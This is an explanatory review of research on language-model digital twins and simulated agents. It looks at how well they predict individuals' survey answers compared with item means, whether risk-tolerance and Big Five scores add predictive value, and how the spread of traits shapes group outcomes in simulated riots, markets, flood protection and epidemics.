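Ahn and colleagues tested this simple prediction against language models on four datasets. They always calculated the item mean from other people's answers only. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, but its exact definition varies between rows.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
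| Repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The second row shows that a high score on this kind of test doesn't require information about the individual. Toubia and colleagues found that their twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins reached 89% of retest accuracy, but the item mean, which is the average answer to each question, reached 93%.

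A twin can know something about a person and still do worse than the item mean, for the same reason as an agent that follows its risk score too closely. Suppose the twins' deviations correlate at r with the real ones and are s times as widely spread. If the squared error from predicting the item mean is 1, the twins' squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs

This is below 1 only if s is less than 2r. In the new studies, r was about 0.24 and the twins' answers typically had 0.63 times the spread of human answers. The formula gives

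1 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 1.10

or about 10% more squared error than the item mean. The twins differ from one another less than people do, but still more than their limited knowledge of individuals justifies.

This calculation favours the twins because it assumes no error in their estimate of the average human answer to each question. In the new studies, that error averaged 8.6 points out of 100.

The comparison with the item mean shows that an accuracy of 75% is not evidence that a digital twin reflects a particular person. Twins can still be useful for new questions, which have no item mean until somebody has answered them. A company testing a new product has no earlier answers to use, so a twin may be its best source.

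### What the profiles miss

If deviations were mostly noise, no profile could predict them and the twins' weak results would be unavoidable. Ahn and colleagues tested this on 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the participants' profiles, but not their earlier answers to these questions.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | How much of it the twins recovered |
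|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | about a third |
| Specific to the question | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | none (unpredictable) |

A person's own answer to the same question four weeks earlier recovered 58% of the question-specific part, about six times as much as the twin did, so most of what the twins missed was predictable. However, some of what was stable over four weeks would change over several years.

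Traits could account for more of the differences between people than the 6.4% attributed to the general tendency. In the invented example, both questions are about risk, so the general tendency resembles risk tolerance. But the 49 real questions covered many topics, so a general tendency across all of them is little more than a habit of giving high or low answers. Risk tolerance would affect answers about risk but few others, so its influence would mainly count as question-specific. The figures do show that one overall score per person could not predict most of the answers.

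The twins recovered far more of the question-specific part of people's answers on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the recovered part amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it amounted to only 0.4%, although the stable, question-specific part of people's answers was almost as large. The profiles include political party and ideology, which probably explains much of the difference.

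For the other questions, the profile may lack relevant information or the model may fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, but they found evidence that the model leaves some information unused. A simple regression on the same profiles explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question which parts of a profile were relevant, whereas a language model has to infer this from its general knowledge.

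Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human answers made the twins differ more from one another without making them more like the people they represented. In the new studies, the spread of their answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the question-specific part that the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance.

Most of these models are old by late 2026 standards. Ahn and colleagues also scored the twins that Peng and colleagues had run on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which explained less of the deviations than GPT-4.1 did. Ahn and colleagues did not test any model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

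### Why the German twins did better

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained a much higher correlation using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They built twins of 500 people from up to 766 answers each and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. They compared 60 set-ups, which differed in the model, the amount and format of the information, and whether the model reasoned before answering. The models were Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

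The best correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on and all the information given as the original questions and answers. That is three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' new studies. With predictions this accurate, one could tell which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time, compared with 56% at the lower correlation.

Picking the best of 60 results exaggerates the difference only a little, because even the worst of the 12 set-ups with all the information had a correlation of 0.446. Better models are also unlikely to explain the difference, since larger ones such as GPT-5 did not raise the correlation in the new studies.

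Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each answer in the German survey is more informative about the individual than the personality and reasoning questions in Twin-2K-500 are. They found that adding questions helped, while choosing the ones on which people differed most did not. But the number of questions cannot explain the gap between the two datasets, because the German twins already had correlations between 0.35 and 0.49 with about 400 answers per person, fewer than in Twin-2K-500.

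The test questions explain more. With only basic demographic facts, the German twins had correlations of 0.25 to 0.36, higher than the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues obtained with full profiles, so the German questions were easier to predict even without detailed information.

Many of the questions are about facts. About 22% concern migration and integration, 16% housing, 15% employment, and 12% income, taxes and social security. Only seven questions (3.8%) concern attitudes, values and personality. Facts about a person's life are much easier to infer from one another than opinions are. Someone's employment status, for example, is a strong clue to their working hours and income. The survey also includes many refugees and other migrants, whose circumstances may differ sharply from those of people born in Germany. Such large differences make it easier to rank people correctly.

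The profiles also contained questions closely related to the test questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates and then set aside a random fifth of the remaining questions for testing, which left other questions on the same topics in the profiles. This would explain why detailed information helped so much more in Germany, where it raised the correlation by about 0.22 on average, compared with 0.05 in the new studies.

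Park and colleagues' agents beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, while the twins in the new studies did slightly worse than the item mean. Related questions probably also explain this difference, because Park and colleagues' full profiles contained the rest of the same social survey, so an agent could infer one political or religious attitude from others. The newer model explains less of the agents' success. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier ratio of 0.86 for agents with an interview and a survey, already well above the 0.75 for the most common answer.

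A stricter test of the German twins would remove whole topics from their profiles. For risk tolerance, a researcher could leave out every question about risk, saving and investment, then check whether the twins still predict who is willing to buy shares. Park and colleagues came closest in their personality test, where they removed all the questions about the trait they were predicting. Their agents still predicted better than the average score did, but the agents could use the interview and the other four traits.

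A profile meant to predict one person's answer should therefore contain information relevant to the question. An adviser simulating a client's reaction to a fall in share prices would do better to ask the client about past losses and investments than to add another hundred personality questions. If the client has already answered the question being simulated, that answer is likely to be a better guide than the simulation.

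## Do trait scores add anything to demographics and past answers?

Adding personality scores to a demographic profile usually slightly improves a language model's predictions about individuals. The scores help much more when the target is a similar trait. They seem to help least when the profile already contains the person's past choices.

A trait score can only add what the rest of the profile lacks. Suppose the existing information correlates with a behaviour at *a*, the trait score correlates with the behaviour at *b*, and the two correlate with each other at *c*. The best weighted sum of the two then correlates with the behaviour at

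√((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

In this example, a risk-tolerance score correlates at 0.2 with buying shares, which is high for risk tolerance and everyday behaviour. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Already in the profile | Correlation with buying shares | Correlation with the risk score | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Past investments | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

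In this example, the score clearly improves on demographics for predicting share purchases, but it adds nothing to past investments because they already contain any relevant information it provides.

### Big Five scores on top of demographics

A researcher measuring what a trait contributes has to add it to a profile without changing anything else. Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, using profiles of 124 Americans who had each spent two hours answering 141 questions. The researchers tested seven models on 72 multiple-choice questions about people's values, habits and social behaviour. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, one of the better models.

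| Profile | Correlation | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5% |
| Demographics | 0.624 | 35.1% |
| Demographics and life stories | 0.642 | 37.7% |
| Demographics and Big Five | 0.656 | 38.6% |
| All of these and social behaviour | 0.667 | 39.7% |
| Life stories and Big Five, no demographics | 0.658 | 39.7% |

Adding the Big Five scores gave about two and a half more correct answers out of 72. As in Park and colleagues' personality test, the correlations look high because they are calculated across each person's answers rather than across people. GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.448 without any information about the person. The fullest profile is also hard to judge because it includes information on social behaviour, which some test questions also cover.

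Personality scores did little to reduce stereotyping in the simulated agents. Among the real participants, people with similar demographics gave only slightly more similar answers (the correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity was 0.13). Among agents given demographic profiles, this correlation was about 0.27. Adding Big Five scores lowered it only to 0.23, while adding people's own life stories lowered it to 0.14.

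Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, ran a similar comparison with 177 people and 91 psychological attributes. GPT-4o answered for each person twice, once from demographics alone and once from demographics plus their Big Five scores. Adding the scores made the simulated answers slightly more similar to each person's own and modestly improved the correlations across people. It had a much larger effect on under-dispersion, the tendency of simulated answers to vary less from person to person than real ones.

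A wider spread can make exact predictions worse. If personality scores raise the correlation *r* from 0.15 to 0.20 and double the relative spread *s* from 0.4 to 0.8, the squared error under the previous section's formula, 1 + s² − 2rs, rises from 1.04 to 1.32, even though the agents rank people better. Part of the spread may also be random variation between runs, which would explain why the typical error in Stojanov's study fell mainly after averaging several simulated responses for each person.

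In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, even much longer profiles, which included personality scores and hundreds of other answers, added little. Ahn and colleagues estimate that these profiles recovered only about 9% of the stable, question-specific differences between people.

### Giving a model the correct personality

A trait score may add little because it is uninformative or because the model uses it badly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* separates these explanations with a task for which the scores contain all the information needed. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Big Five scores of 125 Facebook users, then asked each model to complete a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as each user. They compared the scores from these questionnaires with the ones they had supplied.

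The task needs little psychological insight, because each trait score is the average of 12 answers from 1 to 5. A program could match any score to within 0.04 points by choosing answers with the right average. But only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. For these two traits, its errors were smaller than those from guessing typical scores, both for people near the middle and for those in the lowest and highest quarters. Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral often did well near the middle but were little better than such guesses for at least one of the outer quarters.

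Inferring personality from the users' Facebook posts was harder still. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population's scores. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that makes everyone sound open-minded would produce the same pattern.

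All four models are old, and newer ones may follow a personality profile more faithfully. A small gain from adding trait scores could be partly due to the older models using the scores poorly.

### Which information predicts a trait?

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted Big Five scores instead of using them as predictors. They used the Twin-2K-500 survey and varied what the profiles contained. The models were Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The table shows the correlation between real and predicted trait scores, averaged over the five traits and four models.

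| Information in the profile | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and decision tasks | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.18 |
| Both, plus measures correlating below 0.3 with the traits | 0.29 |
| Both, plus measures correlating below 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both, plus measures correlating above 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Both, plus all psychological measures | 0.65 |

The closely related measures alone did almost as well as the full set. They include a separate conscientiousness scale, so predicting conscientiousness partly means predicting one questionnaire from another. The results of a second test, with 702 people, a different personality questionnaire and answers collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, also favoured the closely related measures.

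The figure for reasoning and decision tasks matters most for predicting behaviour. These tasks include classic tests of how people judge probabilities and respond to gains and losses. If people's answers reveal so little about their personality, personality scores probably reveal little about their answers. When Zhang and Ma used full profiles to predict the tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlation could have arisen by chance.

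### Predicting risk tolerance itself

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used the model Qwen 3 14B to predict survey answers about retirement and money, including financial risk tolerance. The answers came from people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who took part in a European survey on ageing. One set of agents had seven demographic facts per person. The other also had the rest of the person's answers, about 175 in all. Garzón and colleagues compared both sets with a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each question on other people's answers to it.

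The score is a correlation for some questions and a weighted F1 for others. F1 is higher when a method identifies more of the people who gave each answer and assigns that answer to fewer people who didn't. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Question | Score | Demographics | Survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk willing to take | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Time horizon for saving | F1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
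| Sum involving compound interest | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Chance of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

For risk tolerance, survey answers improved the predictions, and the language model roughly matched the random forest without any training on the question. This is a good result for the agents, but the forest was a modest baseline, with only ten small trees for this question. Still, forests predicted individuals better than the survey agents on 11 of the 15 questions that Garzón and colleagues tested, including ten on subjects such as health and job satisfaction.

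The survey agents also came closest to the overall distribution of risk answers. About 11% of their answers would have to change category to match the real distribution, compared with 16% for the demographic agents and 26% for the forest. Both kinds of agent were still less risk averse than the people they represented.

The profiles kept questions closely related to the one being predicted, so some of the gain may come from answers about saving and investing. The comparison shows that past answers help predict risk tolerance, but not how much a risk-tolerance score would add once a model has those answers.

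Garzón and colleagues also tested whether agents built from an American survey reproduce the links between risk tolerance and saving. Agents given only demographics reproduced the finding that people save more when they tolerate more risk, think further ahead and know more about retirement planning. Only agents given survey answers reproduced significant interactions among these three factors, and their estimates sometimes differed from the original study's in size or direction.

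### Personal information and experimental choices

The largest test of whether personal information improves prediction is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues gave models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families a short interview about the participant before the record of each session, then measured whether this raised the probability the model gave to what the person actually did.

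The interview made almost no difference, with an effect between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. By comparison, training a model to follow instructions made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average.

The interview gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, plus questionnaire results where an experiment had collected them. Only the questionnaire results could measure traits. Age is not a trait, because everyone ages at the same rate and people of the same age can differ widely in personality. Gender, nationality and education also mainly place a person in a group. The overall figure does not isolate the contribution of the questionnaire results, so the study is much stronger evidence against adding demographics than against adding trait scores.

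The record of a session also includes the person's earlier responses. A model predicting someone's fiftieth choice between lotteries can use the previous 49, which are probably better evidence of how that person chooses than age or a general questionnaire. This resembles the example of past investments, where the risk score was redundant.

Adding personality scores to records of past behaviour might even make predictions less accurate. Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You* describes a test against two years of grocery purchases by American households. Removing Big Five scores and leaving only the purchase histories improved accuracy by 17% to 160%, depending on the model. The proposed explanation is that the models acted out the personality and neglected the purchases. However, the article is a trade-magazine piece by a company founder and gives few details of the method,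 so it is a reason to test for this problem but not good evidence of its size.

### When a trait score helps

The evidence that trait scores help is strongest when the outcome being predicted resembles the trait questionnaire. Zhang and Ma's correlations rose from 0.18 to 0.64 when the profiles included closely related measures. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models received only the Big Five answers of 816 people and filled in nine other psychological scales for them. The correlations between the scales closely matched the human pattern (R² above 0.88). This shows that the models can reproduce which traits tend to go together, but not how accurately they predicted each person. A score for willingness to take financial risks should help more with questions about investing than with questions about health or work.

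A trait score should also help more for people far from the average. An average score predicts average behaviour, which a model would predict anyway. If the trait and the behaviour correlate at 0.2, someone two standard deviations above average on the trait should be 0.4 standard deviations above average in behaviour. Using the score correctly then reduces the expected squared error for such people by about 14%. But in the Facebook test, three of the four models used personality scores least reliably for people in the top and bottom quarters, so a modeller has to check that the model uses the score for these people.

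Trait scores could plausibly help when little else is known about a person, but this is less well tested. The scores gave small gains over demographics in both direct comparisons, by Venkit and colleagues and by Stojanov. Binz and colleagues found no useful gain when models could see earlier responses, but most of the information they added was demographic. These studies differ in their targets and models, so they cannot show that past answers make trait scores redundant.

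None of these studies isolates the effect of adding a risk-tolerance score. A direct test would simulate the same investors with and without the score, first from demographics alone and then with their past investments added, and compare the predictions with what they later bought. It would report results separately for unusually bold and unusually cautious investors. It should also include a regression given the same information, because if the score improved the regression's predictions but not the language model's, that would show that the language model was using the score badly.

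## Do fixed traits improve predictions about groups?

Giving simulated people different fixed traits can improve forecasts for a group even when individual behaviour is unpredictable. It helps most when behaviour changes abruptly at some level of the trait, or when people react to what others do. In some simulations it makes almost no difference. Even with a realistic spread of risk tolerance, language-model agents can react to each other much less than people do.

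### Why the spread matters

An agent choosing between a guaranteed $30 and a 50% chance of $100 takes the gamble if r, its risk aversion in the utility formula, is below about 0.42. The table shows two groups of 100 agents with the same average r.

| Group | Average r | Agents who gamble |
|---|---|---|
| All have r = 0.4 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 50 have r = 0.2 and 50 have r = 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 |

If real people resemble the second group, a modeller who gives everyone the average will predict twice as many gamblers as there are. The modeller does not need to know who has which value to get the total right. A program that assigned the two values at random would predict only about half of the individual choices correctly, but it would still get the correct total of 50.

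Variation in a trait within a group doesn't affect the group's average behaviour when behaviour rises in proportion to the trait. If people bet $10 for every point of self-rated risk tolerance, a group with an average rating of 5 bets $50 per person, however much the ratings vary. In many economic models, variation has some effect. In some of them, an investor's demand for shares is proportional to 1/r, where r is the investor's risk aversion. If everyone has r = 2, the average of 1/r is 0.5. If half have r = 1 and half have r = 3, it is 0.67, so average demand is a third higher.

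Assigning a trait at random can still give the wrong total for a group if the trait is related to something else that affects the total, such as wealth. Suppose 50 of 100 people are bold and invest all their savings, while the rest invest nothing. Half of the 100 have savings of $9,000 and half have $1,000. The group invests $450,000 if the bold people are the rich ones, $50,000 if they are the poor ones, and about $250,000 if boldness is assigned at random.

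### How one person can stop a riot

The spread matters even more when people influence each other. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. In a crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

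If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Risk tolerance can help set an agent's threshold, along with other factors. In Epstein's model of rebellion, an agent with a grievance of 0.4 that can see one police officer rebels alone if its risk aversion is 0.2, waits until two others have rebelled if it is 0.5, and waits for four if it is 0.8.

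Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but just above that value almost everyone does.

Even a perfect description of a population may not be enough to predict what one crowd will do. Suppose each person in a city will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and the city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99. If a random 100 of them gather, about half of such crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because the crowd lacks either a person who would riot first or a person who would join after one other.

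Real crowds may be easier to predict than these examples suggest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to exact thresholds. In the second crowd above, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might occasionally join after seeing a single rioter, and the riot would continue. Simulated agents that always follow their thresholds can therefore make group outcomes look more sensitive to small differences in thresholds than they are.

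### Protecting homes from floods

In *Uncertainty in boundedly rational household adaptation to environmental shocks*, Taberna, Filatova and colleagues (2023) simulated 3,000 households in the Miami region to measure how much differences between people matter. Each household could wet-proof its home (limit the damage when water gets in), dry-proof it (keep the water out) or raise the whole building, which costs the most.

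The study ran the same case with four populations, in which households were either rational or survey-based, and either identical or varied. Rational households protected their homes whenever doing so was worth the cost and they could afford it. The decisions of survey-based households also depended on attitudes that Floridians had reported, including how much they worried about floods and whether they felt able to carry out the work. These attitudes are not the same as risk tolerance, and some changed after floods or when neighbours protected their homes. The table shows how far uptake of protection in the other three populations fell below that of identical rational households.

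| Households | Wet-proofing | Dry-proofing | Raising the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, varied | 3–4% | 3–4% | 22% |
| Survey-based, identical | 14% | 16% | 40% |
| Survey-based, varied | 25% | 28% | 40% |

Differences in income and expected damage hardly affected uptake of the two cheaper measures, which most households could afford. Differences in attitudes lowered uptake of those measures by a further 11–12%, but had no additional effect on raising homes. For all three measures, switching from the rational rule to the survey-based one had a larger effect than letting attitudes vary after the switch.

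A correct total can also hide errors about parts of the population. The simulations with identical households underestimated the losses of households with medium income and education by almost a third.

The survey-based results agree with evidence that real households protect their homes less than would make economic sense. However, Taberna and colleagues report checking the simulation mainly against known patterns in regional economies, such as lower output after a flood, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

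### Swings in share prices

A trait can also drop out of a group result completely. In the simulated stock market of Yuan and Chen, in *Impact of Investor's Varying Risk Aversion on the Dynamics of Asset Price Fluctuations*, an investor's demand for shares is roughly

expected extra return / (γ × variance of the forecast)

where γ is the investor's risk aversion. If everyone has the same fixed γ, a higher value lowers demand for shares, but it lowers it by the same proportion every day. When Yuan and Chen calculate the price on one day relative to another, γ cancels out. Measuring it more precisely would not improve a forecast of how much prices fluctuate in this market.

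With 100 investors who all had γ = 1, price changes roughly followed a bell curve, whereas real markets have many more extreme days. In a second version, the investors started with γ values between 0.2 and 4, and each value drifted at random. The table compares the kurtosis of the price changes, which is higher when extreme changes are more common.

| Period | Bell curve | Varied, drifting risk aversion | Dow Jones index |
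|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| 32 days | 3 | 7.4 | 9.6 |

Yuan and Chen conclude that changes in investors' risk aversion cause the extreme price changes. As evidence, they found that kurtosis depended on how fast risk aversion drifted, and that a second market model gave similar results. But they do not report a simulation in which investors differed in risk aversion but each kept a fixed level, so it is unclear how much of the effect fixed differences alone would produce.

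The simulation also matches real data only partly. In the simulation, the standard deviation of price changes over 32 days was 2.6 times that of one-day changes, compared with 6.1 times in the Dow Jones. γ could be as low as 0.00001, so an investor could want 100,000 times as many shares as one with γ = 1 and the same forecast. A few such investors might have caused many of the extreme days.

Some market patterns do not require personal differences between traders. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to decide whether traders bought or sold, while fixed rules set the price and quantity. These traders reproduced the tendency of shares near their all-time high to earn lower returns afterwards, which purely rule-based traders did not. The language-model traders did not yet differ demographically, so a bias that traders share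 can be enough to produce the pattern.

### Waves of infection

*Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R=1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) simulated an epidemic in which each person had a usual level of risk-taking, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When people kept to that level whatever happened, those who took more risks tended to catch the disease first, and there was a single wave of infection.

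In other runs, people took fewer risks as infections rose and gradually returned to their usual level of risk-taking. One run produced three waves of infection, and another, in which people returned to that level faster, produced nine. On average, each infected person infected about one other, as happened in many countries after the first waves of COVID-19. Manrubia and Zanette compared the general pattern with real epidemics but did not fit the model to case numbers.

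Simulated epidemics can come in repeated waves even when people don't differ from one another. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) represents risk aversion by how readily people start protecting themselves, for example with masks, as infections rise. Its simulation produced several waves even when everyone had the same fixed value, because people took up protection and later dropped it. In both models, the waves came from people reacting to the epidemic.

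In a model by Nguyen and colleagues, differences between people increased the number who caught the disease when few people were cautious and reduced it when many were. Suppose the average rate of taking up protection is 10. If 20% of people are cautious and have a rate of 30, the other 80% must have a rate of 5, so most people protect themselves half as fast as they would if everyone had a rate of 10. If half the population is cautious, with a rate of 15, only the other half slows down to 5. The researchers did not fit their model to data, so it shows that the effect can go either way but not which way it would go in a real population.

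### When simulated people are too alike

Language-model agents that vary less than real people can make a group forecast wrong even if their average is correct. Suppose that each investor sells once prices have fallen by a certain percentage, and that this threshold has an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows the share of investors who would sell in three populations with the same average threshold.

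| Fall in prices | Half the human spread | Human spread | Twice the human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 98% | 84% | 69% |

Agents that are too alike hardly react to a moderate fall, but nearly all of them sell after a large one. When agents differ too much, more of them sell after a moderate fall and fewer after a large one. A test at a fall of 30% would not reveal either error.

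The error can grow if each sale encourages others to sell. In Granovetter's riot model, almost everyone in a crowd with an average threshold of 25 riots if the standard deviation is 15, but practically nobody does if it is half that.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose between three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. The best model predicted each brand's share well, but four models predicted that every customer would buy noodles under every promotion.

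The models did worst at predicting how many packs people would buy. Moon and colleagues measured how far, on average, each simulated quantity would have to move to match the human distribution. The best model was off by 1.47 packs. A baseline that used the distribution of all human answers for every promotion was off by only 0.64. Some models got the average quantity roughly right but the distribution wrong. Asking the models to reason before answering made the distributions worse.

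Simulated markets show similar problems. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, ran an experiment in which traders could calculate that a share was worth 14. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically differed from this value by about 21, because people created bubbles. In markets of 20 copies of the same language model, the typical difference ranged from 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 with GPT-3.5. The agents' trading strategies also varied less than people's.

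Mixing models did not reliably solve this. When Henning and colleagues put six models in the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs. The third run produced a bubble, but a smaller one than people typically create. The agents had no personal profiles, so the experiment doesn't show how a realistic mix of risk tolerance would have affected prices. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

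*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that nearly all agents often took part in trading, compared with only 50–60% of human sellers. Language-model markets can also be less orderly than human ones. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), prices settled at the competitive level less well than in human markets, and different models traded very differently. Adding variety to such a market would not necessarily make it more like a human one.

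### Matching the human spread

One remedy for under-dispersion is to give agents different personas and check that their behaviour varies as much as people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* did this with a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players choose one of nine locations, earning 1 point at location 1, 4 at location 2, and so on up to 81 at location 9. Higher-numbered locations are closer to a predator, and players lose 10 points if it attacks. They have to learn from experience how likely an attack is.

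The researchers estimated each player's attitude to risk, θ, from the chosen locations. The value of location x in their model is

(chance of safety) × (x²)^θ − (chance of attack) × 10^θ

A θ of 1 means the player maximises average points, and a lower θ means more risk aversion. The researchers tried eight persona texts, each on 50 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. None of the texts mentioned the game.

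| Persona text, shortened | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoids risk and takes the safe option | 0.00 |
| Prefers to avoid risk and leans towards safety | 0.00 |
| Chooses the highest average payoff | 0.33 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Finds risk-taking worthwhile and leans towards boldness | 1.40 |
| Finds moderate risks worthwhile and leans towards boldness | 1.43 |
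| Goes for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |
| *People, for comparison* | *0.74* |

With the two plainly cautious texts, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round. Cautious people do take some risks, so these texts did not represent them usefully. Similarly, in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), agents with low risk tolerance rarely traded, and the researcher removed them from the experiment.

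For the main foraging experiment, the researchers chose the texts with values of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40 as the cautious, neutral and bold personas. Taken literally, the "cautious" text describes someone neutral about risk, so a modeller who relied on the wording without testing it would have built a population with the wrong risk tolerance.

The three personas still represent people only roughly. If people's values follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 0.33, about half of those values fall between 0.70 and 1.40, but none of the eight texts has an average in that range.

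The main experiment had 800 agents, of which 400 were bold, 200 neutral and 200 cautious. The next table shows where players chose to forage when alone.

| Players | Average location | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Agents without personas | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Agents with personas | 5.48 | 1.89 |

The agents varied less than people do without personas and more than people do with them, and the personas also made the average agent bolder than the average person. This happened because the researchers chose the mix of personas to compare different kinds of pairs rather than to copy the human population. Based on each persona's average and standard deviation, a mix of about 8% cautious, 70% neutral and 22% bold agents would match the human average and spread. A modeller who has human data for the task can therefore correct both by changing the proportions.

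### Similar compromises without the give and take

After foraging alone, the players formed pairs for 60 rounds. Each player predicted the partner's choice and then chose a location. Both then went to the midpoint and shared the result. In both populations, partners moved towards each other. The table shows how far the average player moved from the location they had chosen alone.

| Player | People | Agents |
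|---|---|---|
| More cautious partner | 0.34 steps | 0.67 steps |
| Bolder partner | 0.54 steps | 0.36 steps |

The total movement was similar, at 0.88 steps for people and 1.03 for agents. But the bolder person compromised more in human pairs, while the more cautious agent compromised more in simulated pairs. A simulation of joint decisions could therefore predict about the right amount of compromise but produce decisions that are too risky.

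The agents also reached their compromises differently from people, who kept adjusting to each other from round to round. If two people were two steps apart, each tended to move about 0.74 steps towards the other in the next round, while agents moved only 0.15. People also tended to return concessions, moving about 0.29 steps closer after a partner moved two steps closer. Agents moved 0.03 steps in return, too little to distinguish from zero.

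Agents hardly reacted to attacks either. With other influences held constant, people moved forward by about 0.17 steps after a successful round and back by about 0.19 after an attack. Agents stayed where they were after a success and moved back by only 0.04 after an attack.

The personas widened the spread of agents' risk-taking, but not of how they assigned credit and blame. After each round, players said how much of the credit or blame was theirs. Agents divided it equally in 74% of rounds and never took all of it, while people used the whole scale.

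These missing reactions would matter most in forecasts of runs and crashes, which happen because people respond to losses and to each other. A simulated population with the right spread of risk tolerance could match investors' behaviour in a quiet market and still fail to reproduce a panic.

The foraging results come from a single model that answered without written reasoning, so newer models or agents that reason first might react more. Strong personas may also have made the agents so predictable that partners had less reason to adjust to one another.

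Choosing a mix of personas to match human behaviour, as in the AI development race, is not the same as predicting that behaviour. The foraging data would allow a fairer test. People chose an average location of 5.66 with the less dangerous of two predators and 4.23 with the more dangerous one. A modeller could choose the mix using only the choices made with the less dangerous predator, then check whether the same agents reproduce the average and spread of choices made with the more dangerous one.

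## When should a trait be held fixed, and when should it vary?

A fixed trait is usually good enough for a simulation that covers one area of life and no more than a few years. The trait should vary if the simulation covers a much longer period, if a crisis occurs during it, or if the policy under test could change people's attitudes. In either case, the modeller should correct the starting value for measurement error. The table lists the main designs.

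| Design | What the modeller has to add | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, corrected for error | The measure's reliability | Two measurements of the same people |
| Fixed value, estimated from the whole sample | The trait's average and spread in the population | Several choices from each of many people |
| New random draw at each decision | The size of a person's day-to-day variation | Frequent measurements of the same people |
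| Separate value for each area of life | One value per area | Several questions about each area |
| Value that updates over time | How long the trait persists, how much it changes, what events do to it | At least three waves of a survey |
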